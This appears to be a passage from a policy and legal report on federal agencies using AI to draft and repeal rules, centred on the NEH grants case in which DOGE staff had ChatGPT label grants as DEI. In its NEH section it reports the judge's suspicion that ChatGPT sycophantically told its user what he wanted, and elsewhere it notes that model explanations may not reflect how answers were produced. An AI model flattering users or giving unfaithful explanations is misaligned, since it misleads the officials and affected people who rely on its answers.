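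The opposing view is that reasons nobody weighed are not the agency's reasons. Ascher and Lewis base it partly on the text of the APA, under which an agency adopts a rule "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". On this reading, an official who approves a model's draft unread has not considered that matter. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, goes further and argues that AI-drafted justifications can't be lawful at all, a position she restates in an essay with Ascher, *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*. In her view, agencies owe the public human analysis and reasoning as well as a human decision, so putting a "human in the loop" is not enough.

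Dooling's version seems too strong. Agency heads have always signed preambles that other people wrote, and the first *Morgan* decision allows it. A lawyer who checks every sentence of a model's draft against the record, and changes what she disagrees with, has reasoned about the repeal even though she didn't write the text. The narrower version avoids this objection because it requires only that at least one accountable official has tested the reasons. The 12-minute review of a long preamble would fail that standard, but a week's careful work on the same draft would probably meet it.

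Even the narrower version has difficulties in court. Adam Crews, another contributor to the symposium, warns that today's judges read statutory text closely and may ask where the statute contains a new requirement. The word "consideration" partly answers that question, but Congress did not specify how much consideration is enough, and an official who skimmed the draft can claim to have done some. The *Morgan* rule then stops challengers from asking her what she read. In February 2026 Ascher himself called the arguments against rubber-stamping "reasonable—albeit untested".

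A court can also reject an agency's published reasons if evidence shows they were not the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The explanation was plausible on paper, but the evidence showed that officials had decided first and found the reason afterwards, and the Court called it contrived. An AI model makes this easy to do, since a user can choose the result and ask for the justification. But challengers may struggle to prove it, because courts seldom order the kind of access to internal emails and testimony that the census challengers had.

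Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, said on a panel covered by Government Executive that advanced AI is a "black box", so a court might be unable to tell whether the agency had reasoned at all. Jones and Ünel partly agree, because a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced the answer. This matters if the agency's only ground for a conclusion is that the model reached it, but much less if staff have confirmed the conclusion from the statute and the evidence, because the court can then review their work.

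The raft drill repeal fails under both views because its preamble omits the finding that drills save lives and because the final rule does not answer the captains' letter. The views lead to different results only when a model has produced a complete and accurate preamble that nobody read closely. In that case, the first view better describes how courts usually work, and a challenger would need unusual evidence to win on the second. Jones and Ünel concede that such evidence could matter in a close case, because a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may rule against it after learning that it used AI to develop them.

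Courts have given little direct guidance on AI-assisted repeals. In May 2026 the court in the humanities grants case examined decisions made with ChatGPT, but it ruled on constitutional grounds, and the case did not involve the repeal of a regulation. In August 2026, former federal officials still described reversal in court as a risk of using AI in rulemaking, according to Lee.

### Who can sue, and when

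A challenger first needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the repeal caused and a court can remedy. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), standing is usually much harder to show for someone the government doesn't regulate directly. A repeal often benefits the regulated firms and harms other people. The ferry companies save money and have no reason to sue. A passenger who fears that an untrained crew might one day fail to launch a raft could easily lack standing, because the harm is uncertain. The captains have a stronger claim to standing, since the repeal blocks their licences now. If the drill had no connection to licensing, there might be no one able to challenge the repeal in court, even if it was unlawful.

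Courts review final agency action, so a challenger can't sue over the AI tool's recommendations alone. It has to wait until the agency completes the repeal, even if it obtains the recommendations months earlier. It then generally has six years to sue. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts when the repeal injures the particular challenger, so a company founded later may get its own six years. Some statutes allow far less time. The Clean Air Act generally gives challengers 60 days, which leaves little chance to discover how an agency produced its draft.

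A court challenge can take a long time to win, and the repeal may do its damage before then. The education directive lasted 19 months before Kelley vacated it. A judge had temporarily blocked the cuts, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court let them go ahead while the case continued. Unless a court suspends the drill repeal at the start, ferry crews could go a similar period without practising.

The remedy also depends on what the agency did. Kelley refused the department's request to limit relief to the eight states that had sued, reasoning that vacatur acts on the policy itself. By the same reasoning, a court that vacated the drill repeal would restore the drill on every ferry, no matter who had sued. But courts sometimes leave a badly explained rule in force while the agency writes a better explanation. An agency can also change the law on which it lost. Kelley ruled against the department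 partly because government-wide grant rules don't allow an agency to end a grant over priorities it adopted after making the award. The White House budget office had already proposed in May 2026 to change those rules to allow this, but Congress has delayed the change until at least mid-December.

People who lose grants face a further obstacle, because a court that rules against an agency may be unable to restore the money. In November 2025 Kelley had decided that her court "lacks any power to bring these grants back", as Bloomberg Law's *States' Teacher Grant Claims Split by Jurisdictional Ruling* (2025) reports. So although the states won their case against the directive, they still have to seek the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government.

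## What happened when decisions made with ChatGPT reached a court?

On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York struck down the government's termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants. DOGE employees had used ChatGPT to label grants as related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Judge McMahon held in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that the people who ordered them had no legal power to do so. She did not decide whether relying on ChatGPT's answers was arbitrary and capricious, the question that would matter most in a challenge to an AI-assisted repeal.

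### Three weeks at the humanities endowment

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, archives, museum exhibits and films. Outside experts, NEH staff and a council that includes 26 private citizens normally assess an application before the chair decides. The agency had almost never terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

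In early 2025 the President ordered agencies to end funding for DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". In response, NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with those subjects. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders for the first time. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration.

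DOGE had a target for cuts before it had reasons for them. On the day of that first meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million left to pay, which Cavanaugh thought could "presumably be clawed back". Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

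Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff, who knew the programme, had rated "N/A" because they saw no connection with the banned subjects. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the staff spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, add an explanation, and keep the answer under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he conceded that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the NEH staff reviews or the projects' websites.

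This design made a yes very likely, because almost any study of a culture relates "at all" to diversity if nobody defines diversity. The length limit left ChatGPT no room to express doubt or give a counterargument. When ChatGPT's yes contradicted the staff's "N/A", nobody opened the application to check which was right.

Some of the results were absurd:

- One grant paid for a history of how plastics companies persuaded city governments to change their building and waste codes. ChatGPT's explanation restated the description and added "#DEI". At about 175 characters, it also broke the length limit.
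- Another was for a complete edition of the surviving laws that the ancient Romans had inscribed. ChatGPT's reason was that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".
- A foundation in Albany, New York, wanted to restore the city's oldest building from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT counted this as DEI because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it, which would be sycophancy. This is possible, but nobody tested it by running the same descriptions with a different prompt. ChatGPT also answered no to some grants, including a reading programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas. The words "at all" in the prompt could explain most of the bad answers without sycophancy. There is no error rate, because the judge picked her examples to illustrate how incoherent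 the labels were. Someone could calculate one from the roughly 1,160 rows of answers in Fox's spreadsheet, but would first have to define DEI.

### How many grants did ChatGPT's answers decide?

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to produce the final lists. Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so a yes from ChatGPT ruled out keeping it. Grants that received a no still had little protection. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

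Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had a DEI label. If these counts all cover the same set of grants, DOGE also cancelled about 420 of the roughly 460 without a label. The judge found that it cancelled those because the Biden administration had awarded them. Ascher writes that DOGE based more than 1,400 cancellations on ChatGPT's outputs, but the court's findings support a smaller number. Even the 1,057 may include grants that NEH's own staff had rated as DEI.

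ChatGPT probably changed the outcome for few grants, since most of those it labelled would have been on the list anyway. It mainly supplied a written reason for each cancellation, faster than anyone could have read the applications.

### The chairman whose name was on the letters

McDonald did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end. He read some of the explanations and noticed that they made no sense. One grant paid to digitize old medical books that have paper flaps readers can lift. ChatGPT described it as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterized the grant.

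On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this," and added that DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare every grant whose explanation showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

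McDonald knew the subject and caught errors, but he had no power to correct them, so more time or better training would not have helped him. This was a different failure from automation bias.

Between 1 and 3 April, three weeks after the first meeting, Fox emailed DOGE's termination notices from an address outside NEH's official system. The notices carried McDonald's name, but he testified that he had not typed the signature. In one version of the letter, DOGE claimed that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had complied. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients could not learn from it how DOGE had chosen which grants to terminate.

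### From 27 documents to 3,700

Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients followed on 12 May. The government then had to give the court the administrative record, and it produced 27 documents, all created by NEH. They contained no account of how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria, or whether software was used.

In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson testified under oath. This material revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for records in good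 faith.

In a preliminary ruling in 2025, before the new evidence came out, the judge thought the challengers were likely to win on free speech but was not persuaded that DOGE lacked authority. The challengers added an equal-protection claim later, when they amended their complaints after discovery. Two of the three grounds on which they eventually won therefore depended on material missing from the 27 documents.

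DOGE staff and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were permanently lost. The scholarly associations asked the court to penalize the government for the loss. The judge refused because the associations had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. The lost messages might have decided a closer case.

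On 6 March 2026, the challengers asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). The judge granted it two months later because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

### No power to end the grants

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, acting with the council's advice, and no statute gives DOGE any power over them. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. The judge found this claim incompatible with his email telling Fox "it's your decision" and with his inability to explain why DOGE had kept some grants and ended others.

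The government's arguments in another case weakened its position. While trying to keep DOGE's records out of a freedom-of-information lawsuit, it had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was a purely advisory body that Congress had not created. McMahon reasoned that such a body can't cancel grants. The President's executive orders didn't give DOGE that power either, since they told it to advise agency heads, and a President can't grant a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution provides.

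This kind of claim is hard to win. Because the challengers brought it outside the APA, they had to show that DOGE had plainly exceeded its powers and that they had no other adequate way to have a court review its conduct. An ordinary dispute over what a statute means would not have been enough.

### Free speech

The government relied on Supreme Court cases establishing that it may choose its own messages and that Congress may decline to pay for other people's. In one, *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family-planning projects from promoting abortion.

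McMahon found two differences from *Rust*. First, NEH grants pay for the speech of private authors, and the agency's terms require a notice that the work does not necessarily represent its views. Second, the officials in *Rust* were enforcing a limit that Congress had written into the statute, but Congress set no such limit for NEH. It told the agency to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including minority and tribal communities. DOGE had treated such work as disqualifying.

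The judge therefore held that DOGE had ended grants because of the viewpoint it thought they expressed, which the First Amendment forbids. It didn't matter whether ChatGPT had labelled a grant correctly, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the violation. The edition of Roman laws expressed no view on DEI, but DOGE had ended its grant because it thought the edition did.

The judge also held that the government punished people for a perceived political association when it ended grants because the previous administration had awarded them. This holding covers the grants that had no DEI label.

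### Equal protection

The Constitution's equal protection guarantee almost never allows the government to treat people differently because of their race. ChatGPT's answers were direct evidence that DOGE had done so. ChatGPT answered no for the West Texas programme because it "focuses on veterans", but yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the project recognized their contributions. The judge found no difference between the two that justified ending the discussions.

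Fox's testimony confirmed that he shared this approach. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a mob killed Black people during Reconstruction, he agreed with the DEI label because "it's focused on a singular race." He also said he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race.

When the government classifies by race, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government did not seriously attempt this. It argued for a much more lenient test, requiring only a rational link to a legitimate aim such as cutting waste. The judge held that the terminations failed even that test, because the race or religion of the people a project studies does not measure the project's merit or cost.

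### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

The government also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the grant descriptions, so ChatGPT's answers should not count as the government's own classifications. McMahon, who called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", summed up the defence as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and compared it with the excuses available to lawyers who file briefs with invented citations.

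Her reasoning depended on how DOGE had used ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the answers word for word into his lists. The government could not name a grant that Fox had saved after disagreeing with a "yes" from ChatGPT. She held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, those classifications are the government's own "for constitutional purposes".

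If a lawyer at the ferry agency reads a model's explanation, finds it wrong and discards it, the agency has adopted nothing. The case is harder if she keeps the model's label but writes a better reason for it. It is also harder if a model favours one group, its explanations never mention race, and the official who relies on it doesn't know about the bias. The judge didn't need to address either situation, because the explanations in this case openly mentioned race and Fox agreed with them.

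### The claim that the court left undecided

The Authors Guild and the individual recipients had also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious under the APA. In 2025 the Supreme Court suggested in two emergency orders that ordinary federal courts may have no power to hear APA claims over cancelled grants, because such claims can amount to demands for money under a contract, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The challengers conceded that the orders appeared to rule out their APA claims for now, but reserved the issue for appeal. Since McMahon could order the same relief on the other grounds, she decided to wait for a full Supreme Court ruling.

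The claim looks strong on the facts. Nobody had read the applications, many of the explanations didn't support the label, and DOGE had not considered how people relied on the money. NEH had required one recipient, the English professor Elizabeth Kadetsky, to take a year's leave to write her book, and DOGE cancelled her $60,000 grant a month before it was to start. The judge cited *State Farm* and the census case to explain why the 27 documents were inadequate. She did not hold that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on a chatbot's unchecked answer.

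A challenge to a repeal probably wouldn't meet the same obstacle, because the captains' association would be asking the court to restore a rule, not to award money. In one of the two emergency orders, on research grants, the Supreme Court suspended the part of a ruling that had set aside the grant terminations but left in place the part that had set aside the agency's guidance. A court reviewing an AI-assisted repeal will therefore probably have to answer the question this case left open.

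### What the winners got

The judge declared the terminations void, ordered the government to withdraw the notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling, and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. Her earlier injunction had already stopped NEH from committing the money elsewhere. But she did not order the government to pay anyone, and recipients might have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to enforce payment. The ruling came 13 months after the notices, when the planned periods of several grants had already ended.

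NEH may still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant. The judge also accepted that a new administration can set different priorities for future awards.

### How far the ruling reaches beyond grants

The constitutional grounds would be of little use against most repeals, because a prompt about whether a statute requires the raft drill doesn't single out anyone's opinions or race. In the humanities case, the prompt was evidence of the motive, and Ascher notes that evidence this plain is extremely rare in constitutional litigation.

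DOGE would probably have lost without ChatGPT too. Fox's keyword list included "gay" and "tribal", Cavanaugh's spreadsheet was called "Biden Grants", and neither man had any authority over the agency's money. If they had reviewed the descriptions by hand, the terminations would have been just as unlawful, but that would have been harder to prove. ChatGPT gave the challengers hundreds of written reasons that referred to race, religion or sex. An agency could avoid leaving such evidence by asking more neutral questions.

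The ruling on authority is more relevant to rules, but only if outsiders really make the decision. HUD's own staff could reject any deletion that SweetREX proposed, and HUD would have issued the final rule. Someone challenging such a rule would need evidence like McDonald's email to show that the staff could not really disagree.

That evidence may also be harder to get in a challenge to a repeal. The 27 documents contained no explanation of how DOGE had chosen the grants, so the gap was obvious. A repeal comes with a published preamble, and a model can write one that appears to explain everything. A judge who sees an explanation that looks complete has less reason to order the government to search for more documents or to let challengers question officials.

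One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the government has appealed. In the trial court, it argued that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agrees, it could throw out the judgment without considering ChatGPT.

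## How can outsiders find out that AI was used?

Outsiders usually learn that an agency used AI to help write or repeal a rule only when an employee talks to a reporter or a lawsuit forces the agency to release its files. The rule's published text seldom reveals it. Agencies publish lists of the AI tools they use, but the lists don't identify the rules each tool was used on, and HUD's list omitted the tool it had used to pick regulations for repeal.

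### The information gap

A litigant can't challenge a rule over an agency's misuse of AI without knowing that AI was used to help write it. Bridget Dooling calls this lack of knowledge an "information gap" in a forthcoming article, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She writes that agencies do not acknowledge their use of AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected. The Environmental Protection Agency has announced that it will use AI to sort public comments under human supervision, as Ascher and Lewis note, but the captains' association can't learn from that general announcement whether software sorted its letter.

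The gap matters most when a repeal looks sound on paper. If the preamble is complete, the captains need evidence of how the agency produced the text to argue that nobody considered the reasons in it.

The presumption of regularity, the courts' starting assumption that officials did their duties properly, makes that evidence hard to get. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, explains that courts ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about how it reached a decision, which material it relied on and why it acted. This is sensible, since judges can't investigate the history of every preamble. But a judge will want evidence of irregularity before letting the captains search the agency's files, which is where that evidence is.

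The public has never known which staff members wrote a rule, or whether an outside interest supplied the wording. Dooling thinks this might have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI undermines it completely. She accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately help, but thinks only people should make policy decisions. She doubts that the APA and current case law can enforce that limit.

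Courts could act on much of her argument without assuming that agencies act in bad faith. They could keep trusting an agency's statement about how it wrote a preamble, but stop inferring that people wrote it when the agency doesn't say.

### Can anyone tell from the text?

A detector estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a passage, usually from statistical patterns in the wording. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. By OpenAI's own figures, it flagged 26% of AI-written passages and 9% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 preambles, a detector with those rates would flag 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 that people wrote, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

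Newer detectors may be far better. One that caught 95% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text would flag 95 of those preambles correctly and 9 wrongly. But preambles are hard to classify because lawyers copy stock phrases from earlier rules, several people edit each draft, and someone may have rewritten half of what the model produced. A developer can also build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into a model's choice of words, but heavy rewriting weakens it.

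Even a correct result from an AI-text detector would establish only that a model produced the words. A judge would also want to know whether a lawyer then spent 12 minutes or a week checking them. No detector can help if a model chose which rule to repeal and a person wrote the notice.

### What the court record leaves out

The administrative record may not include an agency's AI prompts. The agency compiles the record, and under the presumption of regularity, courts assume it is complete. Agencies also leave out internal deliberations, such as a lawyer's memo on the weak points of a draft, so that staff can give candid advice. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that such papers aren't part of the record, so an agency normally doesn't have to list the ones it left out. If the ferry agency treats its exchanges with Gemini as deliberation, the captains may never learn that those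 exchanges exist.

There is more reason to include factual material in the record. If a model produced the $4 million cost estimate by analyzing ferry operators' accounts, there is a strong case for including its analysis, much stronger than for including a prompt that asked for reasons to end the drill.

A judge can order a fuller record, as one did in the humanities grants case, but that may not end the dispute. The challengers in that case then had to ask for documents that the government had withheld or redacted, according to *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026).

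### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for existing records, whether or not they could sue over a rule. The agency doesn't have to create records or answer questions. A requester can therefore ask for every prompt that HUD staff used to review a particular set of regulations, but HUD doesn't have to answer if asked whether it used AI.

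Agencies must respond to records requests within 20 business days, about four weeks. A comment period may last only 30 days, so even an on-time response would leave commenters almost no time to use it. Many responses take far longer. Student Defense (2025), a legal group that represents students, sued the Department of Education over records of its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. The group sued again the following June, by which time two requests about AI in rulemaking had gone unanswered since February, according to Student Defense (2026).

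Backlogs cause some of the delay. The Department of Homeland Security processed about a million FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, but the number pending still rose from 221,068 to 245,572, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*.

The HUD files show how late outsiders can learn that AI was used. Democracy Forward began asking agencies about AI and deregulation in March 2025. On 1 October it sued HUD and three other agencies for records on SweetREX and related uses of AI. The agencies' answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), filed on 30 January 2026, denied every allegation it did not specifically admit. Such denials are common in these filings, so this one reveals little about SweetREX. The *Lever* reported on HUD's released files in April. DOGE had planned to finish its repeals by 20 January.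 On that schedule, the public would have seen the files three months after the last repeal.

Democracy Forward, which has lawyers, has sent dozens of requests to more than fifteen agencies and is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them. It also had to interpret what it received. It concluded that "the system" in the HUD emails meant AI partly because HUD had produced the emails in response to a request for AI records.

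### Are prompts privileged?

HUD withheld many of its files, claiming that prompts and "deliberative AI input" fall under FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects, among other things, discussions before a decision. The Freedom of the Press Foundation found no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for applying the exemption to prompts. It also points out that agencies can release deliberative material even when the exemption covers it.

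HUD's position has some merit. An official working through a problem may type half-formed questions into a model, and nobody expects her to publish those any more than her web searches or notes. But SweetREX's standing instructions set the same criteria for every section it assessed. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption doesn't cover an agency's "working law", meaning the standards it actually applies. HUD could reply that its tool only made recommendations, but that argument is weaker if staff accepted nearly all of them.

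HUD also claimed a privilege for presidential communications over some records. The Foundation thinks HUD probably did this because the prompts involved DOGE's main office, which considers its papers presidential records. The public generally can't request presidential records until five years after the president leaves office, so this claim could delay disclosure far longer than any backlog.

### Do agencies have to keep the prompts?

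FOIA doesn't help if the agency has deleted the exchange with the AI tool. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve recorded information, in any format, that documents their decisions and activities. Agencies would probably have to keep a prompt that determined which regulations a tool recommended for repeal, but probably not a request to shorten a sentence. They may also discard many short-lived working files once they no longer need them. In less clear cases, an employee may have to judge what to save, possibly before anyone knows that the rule will end up in court.

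The act gives outsiders no direct right to sue over a deleted prompt. Records also go missing when one agency takes over another's work. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the State Department claimed not to know what was in a warehouse of medical supplies because USAID, the foreign-aid agency it was absorbing, had not shared the data. Marco Rubio headed both agencies and was responsible for transferring the records. DOGE staff worked inside other agencies, so it could also be unclear who has their prompts.

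### What the public inventories reveal

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 also calls for these inventories. The statute covers planned uses, so HUD should probably have listed SweetREX even if it was still a trial, but FedScoop found no entry for it.

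In September 2026 HUD was preparing to launch an AI tool that would analyse every check a grant recipient writes. Like SweetREX, the tool was missing from the department's inventories, although a source said the list was being updated, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026).

Even a complete inventory would leave most of Dooling's gap, because agencies list their AI tools, not the rules they used them on. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* has 28 individual entries and another 14 for commercial products. One of the commercial entries covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for "Generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials". That could mean a press release or the preamble of a workplace-safety rule. Another entry is a deployed tool that scores public feedback by how likely staff are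 to be able to act on it, but it is unclear from the description whether the feedback includes comments on proposed rules.

Short descriptions can also understate what a tool does. Homeland Security lists RelativityOne only as a knowledge retrieval system. FedScoop found a 2024 privacy document showing that staff use it to answer FOIA requests, and that one feature learns from reviewers' decisions and can then mark documents as relevant or not by itself.

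### Asking in a comment, and a duty to tell

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests asking the agency in a comment on the proposed rule. His organization did this when the Office of Personnel Management proposed its "Schedule Policy/Career" rule, which concerned job protections for civil servants in policy roles. The organization asked eleven questions, including which product the agency had used, what prompts staff had entered, what output they got, how they checked it, and whether anyone outside the agency had been involved.

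Ascher bases the request on an agency's duties to explain its computer models and to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule. He concedes that these duties may not cover every use of AI. But an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure, even if it refuses to disclose.

The tactic requires little more than a letter, and a false or evasive answer could later help a challenger overcome the presumption of regularity. Its main weakness is that the agency can wait until the final rule to respond, when it is too late to comment on the AI's work.

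Skerry wants agencies to tell the public, without being asked, which AI they used in a rulemaking, when and how. They would also have to explain in plain language how it affects the outcome and label every document that AI produced in whole or in part. She also recommends public reports that compare AI systems with human alternatives. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking and offers these proposals as harm reduction, so it may not mind if the proposals discourage agencies from using AI.

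Some people who don't oppose AI also support disclosure. Jones and Ünel, who think agencies may lawfully use AI, argue on Notice & Comment that agencies should disclose how they used it in a rulemaking and ideally invite comments on that use. They also cite an executive order from the first Trump administration that directs agencies to disclose relevant information about their AI.

### Objections to disclosure

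AI is now part of ordinary office software. The Department of Labor's inventory includes Grammarly and Microsoft Copilot as writing aids, so Skerry's label could end up on almost every document, and readers would soon ignore it. A narrower duty to label would apply when AI helps to choose rules for repeal, interpret a statute, write the agency's reasons or summarize comments. Some cases would still be borderline, such as when a lawyer asks Copilot to tidy a paragraph and gets back a slightly different argument.

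Disclosure also takes staff time, especially if someone has to remove personal data or trade secrets from the prompts. But the time looks small next to the savings that agencies hope for. An extra hour spent on a disclosure would use up only about 3% of the time that DOGE expected its tool to save. Some of the information may already exist in a usable form. According to HUD's reviewer guide, the system captures only what staff enter in the yellow cells, so the software was evidently designed to collect their changes.

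A more serious problem is that lawyers may become less candid. A lawyer who expects her prompts to be published may stop asking a model, "What is the weakest part of our case?", which is one of the best questions she could ask it. Or she might ask it on a personal account, where the agency keeps no record. Agencies could keep such exploratory questions private and publish only the standing instructions and the exchanges that fed into the decision or the published text. An agency might label an embarrassing prompt "exploratory" to avoid publishing it, but a judge could inspect disputed prompts privately.

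If disclosure is voluntary, it will probably come from agencies with little to hide, because publishing prompts gives challengers material for a lawsuit, while an agency that stays silent benefits from the presumption of regularity. A general duty to disclose would avoid this, particularly if agencies also had to state when they had *not* used AI for the listed tasks.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

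"AI assisted in the preparation of this document" would tell the captains almost nothing. For the raft drill repeal, they would need something like this:

| Item | What the ferry agency would publish | What the captains could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, dates of use and the texts it received | Whether it had the licensing rule |
| Prompts | Standing instructions and the questions as typed | Whether a question assumed that the drill was unlawful |
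| Outputs | The saved answers, including any that staff rejected | Whether the model gave a different answer on another run |
| Reviewer | Job title, legal training, time spent and sources read | Whether a lawyer looked beyond the draft |
| Changes | A comparison of the model's draft with the published text | Whether anyone corrected the errors |

Prompts can reveal instructions that are hard to detect from the outputs. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned, at the panel that Government Executive covered, that officials could decide to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. The resulting summary might still read well. An outsider could discover the omission by comparing the summary with all the comments in the public docket, but could find it much faster by reading the prompt.

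The agency also needs to save the outputs, because the same model may answer the same prompt differently, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time a case reaches court. A job title is probably enough to identify the reviewer. The captains need to know whether a qualified person checked the draft, and publishing names could expose junior staff to harassment.

The agency should publish all of this with the proposed rule, while people can still comment. For a large batch of repeals, it should also publish how many of the tool's recommendations its reviewers rejected. If HUD's staff rejected 200 of the 1,083, they were probably reading them. If they rejected three, either the tool was very accurate or hardly anyone was checking, and a random audit would help show which.

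## Who besides a court can stop or correct the decision?

Outside the courts, only OIRA and Congress can block a federal repeal that the agency wants. The President controls OIRA and can veto an act of Congress, so neither is likely to stop a repeal he supports. Auditors can investigate and publish what they find, but they can't restore a rule. None of these bodies appears to have stopped or reversed a rule because of how an agency used AI.

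### A shorter review at OIRA

OIRA can ask an agency to change a draft rule or send it back for reconsideration. It normally had 90 days to review a draft, or 45 if the draft had barely changed since an earlier review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to the law firm Hobbs Straus (2025). In October 2025 its acting head, Jeffrey Clark, set much shorter limits for deregulatory actions in memorandum M-25-36. OIRA now presumes that these reviews will take at most 28 days if the agency relies on a factual record, and at most 14 if the agency calls the old rule "facially unlawful".

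These limits are shorter than the typical review, which takes about two and a half months according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation. Regulation Writers, a training company, quotes an exception to the limits for complex reviews, for repeals that deregulate whole sectors and for those likely to cause major litigation.

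Under the 14-day limit, OIRA has the least time to review the repeals that depend most on a legal reading. If the ferry agency's draft wrongly calls the raft drill "not authorized", the agency can label the drill rule facially unlawful and get a 14-day review. OIRA would have 28 days if the draft correctly said that the statute permits the drill but that the cost is too high.

OIRA also has less material to review. Clark presumptively waived several of the usual analyses for deregulatory actions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). The National Law Review reports that agencies may also presume that the executive orders on consulting states and tribes don't apply. State agencies hold many of the documents that depend on federal rules, such as Missouri's housing manual, which relies on HUD's definition of income. Without consultation, HUD would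 lose one of its few chances to learn of that link from someone who works with it daily.

Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, fears that the changes will reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Since February 2025, the administration has also required independent agencies to submit their drafts to OIRA. One of these agencies is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where DOGE claimed that its tool had written every deregulatory document.

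Outsiders can ask to meet OIRA while it reviews a draft, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025). They first have to notice the draft on OIRA's public list, which gives the date it received each one. That list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), showed on 19 July that a proposed rule on biotechnology had been pending for 41 days. In a 14-day review, the captains' association would have to spot the title, get a meeting and explain the licensing problem without having seen the text.

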